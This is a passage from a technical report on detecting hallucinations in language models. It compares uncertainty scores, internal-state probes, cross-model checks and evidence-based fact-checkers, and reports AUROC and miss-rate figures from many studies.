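where each P is the total probability of the alternatives of that type. The uncertainty of the whole claim is

uncertainty = 1 − Π CCP(word)

with Π for the product over all its words. Function words such as "the" count as 1.

In an invented example, a model has written "She graduated in", and the possible next words are "law" (probability 0.45), "1958" (0.40), "medicine" (0.10) and "jurisprudence" (0.05). It writes "law". Based on the raw probability, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. CCP drops "1958", because a year doesn't conflict with a subject, and counts "jurisprudence" with "law". The probability becomes 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83, so the uncertainty falls to 0.17, all of it due to "medicine".

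The paper compares CCP with maximum probability, a score equal to 1 minus the product of the raw token probabilities. In a biography of Madonna, maximum probability highlighted a true claim, while CCP highlighted the false statement that she had won 20 Grammy awards. The paper reports that maximum probability produced "a lot more false positives" in the texts its researchers examined, but gives no count. On English-language biographies by four models, with FActScore's verdicts as the labels, CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 and maximum probability's from 0.54 to 0.64.

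CCP also did better than FActScore itself, although FActScore could consult Wikipedia. On 100 human-labeled claims by the model Vicuna 13b, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FActScore 0.72. This was an early sign that a well-designed uncertainty score could compete with a fact-checker, but it is weak evidence today. The sample is small and most claims in such biographies are true, so chance could account for the gap. FActScore also gives only a "supported" or "not supported" verdict, which tends to lower its AUROC compared with a method that gives graded scores. Both the fact-checker and the models are now several years old.

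CCP depends on the entailment model to sort the alternatives correctly. If the model classifies "actress" as contradicting "singer", the formula counts a choice between two true descriptions as uncertainty. The researchers note that their entailment model was trained for a somewhat different task.

### Claims that other answers leave out

Scores that compare sampled answers have a similar problem, because most of the other samples may not mention a true claim. Suppose three of ten sampled answers confirm a claim and seven don't mention it, and the entailment model gives both e and c a value of 0.05 for each of those seven. The agreement formula above then gives each of those seven answers 0.5, and the claim's uncertainty is 0.35. If the formula used e alone, each of them would count almost fully against the claim, and the uncertainty would be about 0.67, so a true but seldom mentioned detail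 would be more likely to be flagged.

Bouchard and colleagues nevertheless found that using e alone worked better in all ten of their tests, which covered five models and two question sets. A likely reason is that invented details seldom recur from one sample to the next, so a claim's absence from the other samples is some evidence against it. Ignoring omissions removes noise but also loses this evidence.

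They also tested a method that turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and compares the replies. It did poorly, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65, partly because many questions had several correct answers. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and the model can truthfully reply "comedian", "writer" or "presenter". Comparing the claim directly with whole sampled answers doesn't require a question. The best claim-level score in each test reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80.

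One of their results shows roughly what these figures mean for false alarms. About 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were true. When the researchers discarded the more uncertain half of the claims, about 90% of the rest were true. Out of every 100 claims, the filter kept about 45 true and 5 false ones, and discarded about 27 true and 23 false ones. Its miss rate was therefore about 18% and its false alarm rate about 38%. Some false alarms were unavoidable, because a filter that discards 50 claims when only 28 are false must discard at least 22 true ones.

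### Learning which uncertainty matters

Shelmanov and colleagues tried to learn the difference between harmless and harmful uncertainty from examples. They attached a small neural network, called an uncertainty head, to a language model without changing the model. For each token, the head receives the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that point and how strongly the model's attention linked the token to the few before it. The head marks the claim's tokens, processes the whole text, averages the results over those tokens and returns the probability that the claim is false.

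The researchers trained the heads on answers to 3,300 requests for biographies. GPT-4o labelled each claim in the answers as supported or unsupported, which cost about $100 per model. They then tested the heads on biographies and seven other subjects. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B, measured by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A random score's PR-AUC equals the share of claims that are false.

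| Subject | Random | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.536 | 0.660 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.485 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.466 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.235 | 0.369 |

The head beat CCP on every subject, including those it had not been trained on, and beat SAPLMA on every subject except landmarks. But averaged over recall levels, about a third of its flags on biographies and nearly two thirds of its flags on events fell on true claims. The rate is higher for events partly because far fewer of the event claims were false. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that the head can still highlight correct text.

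Heads trained only on English also worked in other languages. With the model Gemma 2 9B, the PR-AUC on Chinese biographies was 0.556, against 0.444 for the best score that required no training. The heads added about 5% to computing time. A developer who changes the language model should train a new head, because a Gemma head trained on Mistral's answers did considerably worse than one trained on Gemma's own.

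### Accounting for ambiguous questions

None of these methods is designed to recognise an ambiguous question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) handles this by writing several clarified versions of the question and comparing the model's answers to them. In the example about mixed-up letters, one version could specify a learning disability and another a word puzzle. If the model always answers "dyslexia" to the first and "anagram" to the second, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69, but the answers to each version have an entropy of 0. All the uncertainty came from the question, so there is no reason to flag either answer.

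The drawback is that the model has to answer several questions instead of one. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical questions, considers this too slow for real-time use.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoid the clarified questions. They train one network to predict errors on clear questions, a second to predict errors on ambiguous ones, and a third to estimate the probability a that the question is ambiguous. The final score mixes the first two:

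error score = (1 − a) × (score for clear questions) + a × (score for ambiguous questions)

This raised the PRR of some individual uncertainty scores by more than ten percentage points. The estimate of a is the weak part. On AmbigQA, a set of questions labeled for ambiguity, semantic entropy hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones when Llama-3.1-8B answered (AUROC 0.54). The model's internal states distinguished them better, with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

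### Correct guesses

Even a score free of all these distortions would flag some true statements, because a model can be unsure and still be right. In the second set of answers about Stagecoach, six of the ten named John Ford, and the semantic entropy was 0.90. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag "John Ford", even though it is correct. If six answers had named Howard Hawks and three had named John Ford, the entropy would have been the same, and the flag on "Howard Hawks" would have been right. The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is correct.

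Uncertainty scores can flag true statements even when a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence each, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. Flagging all of them catches the 40 errors but also raises 60 false alarms, while flagging none misses every error. Because the confidence is the same for every answer, separating the true ones from the false ones requires other information, such as evidence from a search.

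## Why uncertainty scores miss confident errors

Most uncertainty scores measure how much a model's answers vary, and a model can repeat a false answer as consistently as a true one. In the Nobel Prize example, the semantic entropy is 0 whether ten sampled answers all name Jon Fosse or all name Haruki Murakami, so any threshold that flags the false answer flags the true one too.

A model can become confidently wrong by learning a falsehood. Training raises the probability of whatever the training text says, so a common misconception can end up as probable as a fact. The model then repeats it in every sample and assigns it high token probabilities, so neither measure indicates uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) concludes that scores computed within one model miss such errors "by construction".

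Researchers who develop uncertainty scores acknowledge this limit. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* likewise notes that a model can make errors with low uncertainty when its knowledge is incorrect or outdated.

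The argument holds fully only if the model processes the falsehood exactly as it processes a fact. In practice, the model may assign slightly lower probabilities to errors than to facts, and its internal activations may differ even when its output does not. Only experiments can show how many errors the scores miss.

### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a false statement that the model gives high probability or repeats across samples. These two signs usually, but not always, occur together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. When they sampled the same questions again, the model repeated the same wrong name for 68.4% of these errors. The rest were less stable, despite their high probability.

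The definition of a self-consistent error is stricter and requires every sample to have the same wrong meaning. Whether an error qualifies depends on the number of samples. If a model has a 95% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time, 15 independent samples will all give that answer only 46% of the time (0.95 to the power of 15).

A model can also get a question wrong that it answers correctly in another setting, and such an error need not be confident. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied nine Qwen and Llama models and found that in 16% to 47% of their hallucinated outputs, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the model committed to an answer. The wrong answer then had a probability of at most 0.8, so a score based on token probabilities might flag the error.

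A model can sound confident even when its sampled answers disagree. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports many wrong answers of this kind, which semantic entropy can catch. Adding a measure of how hesitant the wording was raised semantic entropy's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset tested, including from 0.71 to 0.76 in one and from 0.53 to 0.75 in another. But the improvement comes mainly from detecting firm wording combined with varying answers, a mismatch that self-consistent errors lack because their sampled answers agree.

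### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions the model could answer correctly. They first asked the model each question plainly, once with the most probable token at every step and five times with random sampling, and kept the questions it consistently answered correctly.

They then asked the same questions inside a longer prompt. One version began with a child asking for help with a school project. Another used a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students taking a test. If the model now answered incorrectly, the researchers counted the answer as a hallucination despite knowledge.

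The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that separated equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers with the fewest mistakes. This was a strict choice, because correct answers were far more common in the full data, and a threshold chosen on that data would have counted more hallucinations as certain.

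Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the certainty threshold, so a detector using that threshold would have missed them. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Certainty in hallucinations was about the same for Gemma 2 27B as for Gemma 2 9B, and sometimes slightly higher.

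Simhi and colleagues also checked whether these errors were just noise, since any imperfect score will put some errors on the wrong side of a threshold. They found that the same questions produced confident errors under both prompts more often than chance would predict. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, the overlap between the two sets of errors (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

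The study shows that a model can be confidently wrong without having learned a falsehood. It does not show how often uncertainty scores miss errors in ordinary use, because it counts only hallucinations that an altered prompt provoked on questions the model could answer. It deliberately excludes learned falsehoods, where the model is certain of a wrong answer and does not know the correct one.

### Errors that recur in every sample

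Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, whatever their cause. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They classed the error as self-consistent if an entailment model judged that all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

They then built two test sets for each model, matched in the number of errors and the number of correct answers. The errors in one set were all inconsistent, and those in the other were all self-consistent. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states.

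| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The most striking fall, from 0.88 to 0.46, follows largely from the definition of discrete semantic entropy. When all the sampled answers agree, the entropy is 0, its lowest possible value, so a self-consistent error can at best tie with a correct answer. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it can't exceed 0.5 for these errors. If 92% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.92 / 2 = 0.46.

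This limit is only approximate in the experiment because Tan and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten samples but used 15 to define self-consistent errors. Across their four models and two datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

The other detectors provide better evidence because they don't fail by definition. A model could repeat a false answer 15 times and still give its tokens slightly lower probabilities than those of true answers. Across the eight tests, the AUROC of token probability fell by 0.15 to 0.23, to at most 0.63, and that of P(True) fell by 0.09 to 0.15. The probes' AUROC also fell, but it stayed between 0.75 and 0.86 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset. The internal states therefore contain information about these errors that agreement between samples does not show.

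*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often the sampled answers all had the same meaning when a model hallucinated. The share of hallucinations ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Semantic entropy is 0 in these cases, so it can catch them only at a threshold that also flags every other answer with an entropy of 0.

Token probabilities helped detect some of them. On six of seven datasets, the median token uncertainty in these cases was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations scored below the median for correct answers, so a threshold set at that median would still miss them.

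Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but its detector may miss a larger share of them.

Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and an uncertainty-based detector catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and 10% of the self-consistent ones. It misses 60 + 90 = 150 of 400 errors, or 37.5%. If a larger model makes 100 errors of each type, the same detector misses 20 + 90 = 110 of 200, or 55%. Users of the larger model see fewer undetected errors, but uncertainty is less useful for finding the errors it makes.

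### Errors that survive rewording

Asking the same question 15 times shows whether an answer is stable, but the model might still answer correctly if the question were worded differently. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. None of the versions added a hint. Each question that the model got wrong in its original form received one of three labels:

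- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one version corrects.
- A confabulation is an error that no version corrects, and the model never expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no version gets a correct answer, but in at least one the model admits that it is unsure.

This report calls semantic illusions recoverable errors and confabulations persistent errors. Rephrasing the question rarely corrects even the recoverable errors. For the typical question in this group, only 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer with Gemma 3 12B, and 13% with Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these errors could easily look consistent to a detector that repeats the original question.

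Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. They first used only instructions to give an answer, then added an instruction that allowed the model to respond "I don't know". The table shows how the labels changed and how often seven uncertainty-based methods missed the errors in each group.

| Label | Share, answers only | Miss rate | Share, doubt allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable error | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
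| Persistent error | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

In the first labelling, the methods missed persistent errors about as often as recoverable ones. In the second, they missed half of the persistent errors. The difference came from which errors counted as persistent, not from the methods, which used only the original questions both times. Most of the persistent errors moved to "expressed uncertainty" because the model's answers expressed doubt once the instructions allowed it, and those that remained were harder to detect.

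The figures fit this explanation. The combined miss rate for persistent errors and expressed uncertainty, weighted by their shares, is about 34% in the first labelling and 33% in the second. The 50.4% figure therefore applies to a small group, about 4% of all errors, in which the model kept its answer even when the instructions invited doubt.

This figure is also an average over seven very different methods. The standard deviation across them is 33.5 percentage points for this group and about 25 points for persistent and recoverable errors in the first labelling. Some methods must have caught most of the stubborn errors while others missed most of them. Miss rates also depend on each method's threshold, and the comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, which would show how much each method flagged overall. The result suggests that stubborn errors are harder to detect, but it can't predict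 how often a particular score will miss them.

The share of errors that persist also depends on the questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, persisted across prompts. On the medical test Med-HALT, a much larger share of errors looked like random guessing. An uncertainty score should therefore detect errors better when models guess than when they repeat a misconception.

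### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is phrased, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' use of the word for errors that change from one sample to the next.

In the sotorasib example, a model that answers G12D in one run and G12C in the next is confabulating by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Kim and colleagues would label the G12D answer a semantic illusion, because the model can also produce the correct answer. "Semantic entropy detects confabulations" is a fair summary of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, but under Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation it would mean that the score catches the errors it is least suited to catch. Calling the errors "arbitrary" or "persistent" avoids this confusion.

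### The effects of later training and reasoning

Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes confident errors much more common. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each made 38 to 104 errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95, while the tuned models each made 560 to 2,061, a 10-fold to 35-fold increase.

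These ratios overstate how much information the probabilities lost, because tuning raised the probabilities of correct answers too. For Qwen3-8B, which had the 35-fold increase, a detector that flags every answer with a probability below 0.95 would miss 0.4% of the base model's errors but flag 82% of its correct answers. For the tuned model, it would miss 13% of errors and flag 39% of correct answers. After tuning, the same threshold misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms, so a developer would have to choose a new one.

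AUROC avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones, but other studies found no such collapse. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.79, mostly on chat models from 2023. Ji and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the two question sets that Huang and colleagues mainly used, and found 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on PopQA. Sampling may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for Ji and colleagues, and excluded the least likely tokens, both of which make answers vary less. Huang and colleagues' resampling test also concentrated on confident errors, which are the hardest cases for the score.

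Reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before answering, may also make a model's errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the main measure, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

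Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average. As with model size, the errors became fewer but harder to detect by comparing samples. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on open factual questions could differ.

Asking a model for its confidence as it reasons does not solve the problem either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined 2,017 mistakes that four open models made on mathematics problems. At the first wrong step, the models reported confidence between 95.1% and 99.9%. Their confidence dropped by ten points or more in fewer than 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and fewer than 1.6% of the other three models' errors.

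There is less evidence about commercial models. Althoubi cites a result from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) for gpt-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When more than 80% of the model's sampled answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The questions are multiple-choice, and part of the agreement came from the model's tendency to choose certain answer positions, so the figure probably overstates the problem for open-ended questions.

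Simhi, Tan, Kim, Huang, Theron, Althoubi and their colleagues all tested open models. The newest, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, date from 2025, and none is a leading model of 2026. The leading models know more and make fewer factual errors, so their miss counts would differ. If the trends for size, later training and reasoning continue, a larger share of their errors would be confident ones, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

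### Reading the internal states

One reply to the argument is that a model's activations contain information missing from its output. Tan and colleagues' probes support this, and so does *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which tested probes on the half of TruthfulQA items where each model was most confident. The models got 39% of these items wrong. Two types of probe had a higher AUROC on them than the model's own confidence, by medians of 0.18 and 0.30.

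*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap in written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a text-only classifier. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe indicated an error. Kim and colleagues also found that, among uncertainty methods, those based on internal states were best at catching persistent errors, and that they caught more of these than of recoverable errors.

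Huang and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that a model's internal states give no early warning of confident errors. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, and found that confident errors and confident correct answers developed in almost the same way. But the logit lens shows only which words are becoming more likely. A trained probe can use any pattern in the activations, so it may find a difference that the lens does not show.

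*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the advantage of probes was already available in the model's output, and that the main problem was a badly placed threshold. Suppose a model gives false claims a 70% chance of being true and true claims a 90% chance. A threshold of 50% lets every false claim pass, but a threshold of 80% separates the two groups without a probe. A badly placed threshold could explain many gaps in accuracy, but not a gap in AUROC on a single set of claims, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The advantages that Tan and colleagues found therefore need another explanation.

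Probes can detect some confident errors, but how many depends on the probe's design and training data. A developer needs access to the model's activations and a set of labelled answers. Those answers should resemble the ones the probe will check, since Tan and colleagues' probes did worse on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight tests when they were trained on a different dataset. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier on the final activations averaged an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy.

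### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. When Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, they found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They used this to build a cross-model probe. The program gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trains a probe on the verifier's activations. It then combines the two probes:

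error score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

The weight λ is whatever value works best on a separate set of answers. The verifier processes the answer only once, which takes much less compute than sampling more answers from both models.

The combined score did better on self-consistent errors in every test, with AUROC gains between 0.01 and 0.10. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.73 to 0.83 with probes trained on trivia questions.

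The improvement depended on the verifier. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A verifier with three billion parameters raised it to 0.836 or 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the AUROC was 0.869 and the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use Qwen2.5-7B's activations at all. Such a score no longer measures the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer and works more like a fact-checker that relies on another model's memory instead of documents.

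Simpler versions need no probe. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* measures how low a probability a second model gives to the words in the first model's answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested disagreement between models on the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty scores from the first model. Disagreement was significantly higher for the wrong answers in this group. Systems that save money by running a second model only when the first is uncertain would never compare the models on these answers.

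A second model can't catch an error that it shares. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared gpt-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that the models sometimes chose the same wrong option, each with high agreement among its own samples. The evidence is thin, since one comparison rests on only 12 questions that both models got wrong and is not statistically significant. But different companies train on much of the same public text, so a misconception common on the web is likely to appear in more than one model. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% comes from a single pair of models answering trivia or science questions, and the overlap could be considerably higher on questions about popular myths.

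## Do the two methods fail on different claims?

A fact-checker relies on documents and an uncertainty score relies on the model, so it is reasonable to expect them to fail on different claims. If they do, each can correct some of the other's mistakes. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Uncertainty scores miss widely shared falsehoods, because the model has learned them.
2. Evidence against widely shared falsehoods is easy to find.
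3. Evidence about obscure facts is scarce, so fact-checkers often can't judge claims about them.
4. Models are unsure about obscure facts, so their errors get high uncertainty scores.

Suppose a model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It may repeat this in every sample, so an uncertainty estimate would miss the error, but a search soon finds pages that refute it. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for a little-known basketball player, the search may find nothing, but the model will probably name a different city in each sample, which an uncertainty estimate would detect.

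Neither method helps if the model names the same wrong city every time and the search finds nothing. How well the two methods complement each other depends largely on how common such errors are.

### Confident errors that few people share

The evidence on confident errors supports the first premise. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty can often reveal three causes of hallucination: missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness, and unfaithful generation. For a fourth cause, wrong knowledge, it recommends adding retrieval or editing what the model knows.

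But a model can be confidently wrong about something that hardly anyone believes. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked language models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured how popular each person or city was by counting the Wikipedia language editions that had a page about them. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct one. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a more famous director.

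The pattern was clearest for birthplaces, where the median wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. The model also kept naming the same few places. The pattern was much weaker for films, where the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the correct one.

Familiar associations also raised the models' confidence in some of these errors. For songs, all six models tended to be more confident in a wrong performer when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the performer and the song, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. For basketball players and cities, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative.

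*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar mismatch on multiple-choice questions. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 when they chose an obscure option to 0.03 when they chose a popular one. The size of that fall depends on how often a popular option is correct on the test, so it is a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

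These errors weaken the link between the first two premises. Many people have written about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but a fact-checker can catch a wrong guess about who directed a forgotten film only if it finds a page about the film.

### Whether evidence corrects common falsehoods

The second premise is plausible for falsehoods that really are common. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that misleading claims often recur, so earlier fact-checks are very effective evidence. Researchers usually treat using these fact-checks as cheating, because they may not exist when a claim first appears, but a checker in everyday use has no reason to ignore them.

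Fact-checking may also miss common falsehoods. The web repeats them, so the search may return pages that support them, and the judge may make the same error as the model it is checking.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked seven models to judge claims from memory several times, and called a belief confident if the model gave the same verdict every time. They then showed the model accurate evidence if its belief was wrong and misleading evidence if its belief was correct. GPT-4o had made the misleading evidence by changing names or meanings in real evidence. The table gives the results for confident beliefs.

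| Judge | Kept a correct belief despite misleading evidence | Corrected a wrong belief after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% |

The judges often abandoned a correct belief when the evidence repeated a falsehood, and they kept a wrong belief more than half the time when the evidence refuted it. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67% of its wrong beliefs when it had been unsure and 41% when it had been confident, which suggests that confidence itself makes a judge harder to correct. Part of the difference could come from the claims, which were not the same in the two groups. The test of misleading evidence is also harsher than a normal search, which usually returns both accurate and inaccurate pages.

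A judge may also ignore the evidence and answer from memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked judges for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then removed those sentences and asked again (*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*). A judge that relied on the evidence should have changed its verdict to "not enough information", but the judges often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because the remaining text sometimes contained other evidence for the claim.

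In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about each claim to guide the search for evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved with each kind of text was unique to it, yet the final verdicts changed little. This could mean that the judge handles slanted evidence well, or that the evidence has little influence on the verdict.

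Relying on memory matters because different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The tendency was stronger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of automatic judge. But those judges were grading work against rubrics, and disagreement among the human graders may explain part of the result.

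*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested seven models on whether legal texts supported particular claims. On 290 of the claims (8.5%), at least three models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only eight (0.24%). The paper concludes that most errors are specific to one model and that a vote among several models could catch many of them.

The errors still overlapped much more than chance would predict. If the seven models had erred independently and at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 16% for three or more of them to be wrong on 8.5% of the claims. We would then expect six or more to be wrong on fewer than one of the roughly 3,400 claims, but this happened on 27. In some of these cases, the models relied on their own legal knowledge instead of the cited decision, and accepted a claim that was correct law but that the decision did not support.

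### Whether models are unsure about obscure facts

The third premise, that evidence about obscure facts is scarce, fits the earlier finding that auditors could confirm fewer claims in a machine-written encyclopedia when the subjects were more obscure. The fourth premise, that models are unsure about such facts, is weaker.

One argument for it comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares models to students facing hard exam questions. Training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, so models guess when they are unsure. A guessed answer should vary from one sample to the next, and an uncertainty score should detect this.

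Huang and colleagues found that this description fits base models, which gave low probabilities to unfamiliar names. After instruction tuning, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages received between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The chat format explained only part of the increase, since the three tuned models tested without it still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

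These subjects have Wikipedia pages, so a fact-checker might still catch many of the errors. Huang and colleagues did not run one, so their figures don't show how many errors both methods would miss.

The effect of obscurity also differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 subjects into three levels of popularity and checked the facts that models stated about them. For DeepSeek V3.2, 51% of stated facts were true for the least popular subjects and 63% for the most popular. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76% and 79%, though it recalled fewer facts about obscure subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's errors, let alone the ones it is uncertain about, are concentrated on obscure subjects.

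### A direct comparison

Each premise is partly true, so only a test of both methods on the same answers can show how much their errors overlap. Most older fact-checking datasets don't allow this test because they contain written claims without the probabilities or internal states of a model that produced them. Su and colleagues therefore built UniFact, a test framework that prompts a model with new questions, records the signals that uncertainty scores need, and passes the written answers to fact-checkers.

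They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on six sets of 500 questions each, with answers limited to 30 tokens. Three sets contain general questions, from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The other three contain questions that require combining facts. One set from HotpotQA contains comparison questions, and two from 2WikiMultihopQA contain comparison questions or "bridge" questions, whose answers depend on an intermediate fact.

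A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated using a reference answer and reference passages. Four students then checked 1,602 labels by hand. They agreed with 97.4% of the 890 "hallucinated" labels and 99.0% of the 712 "correct" ones, which leaves about 30 disputed labels.

Su and colleagues compared 13 uncertainty scores with four fact-checkers. Two fact-checkers used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, and two used a small trained classifier based on BERT, an older language model. In each pair, one searched Wikipedia with the question alone and the other with the question and answer together, and both received the top three passages. For each model, the table gives the highest AUROC among the uncertainty scores and the highest among the fact-checkers, with the better of the two in bold.

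| Question set | Llama: uncertainty | Llama: fact-checking | Qwen: uncertainty | Qwen: fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki bridge | **0.699** | 0.649 | **0.721** | 0.590 |
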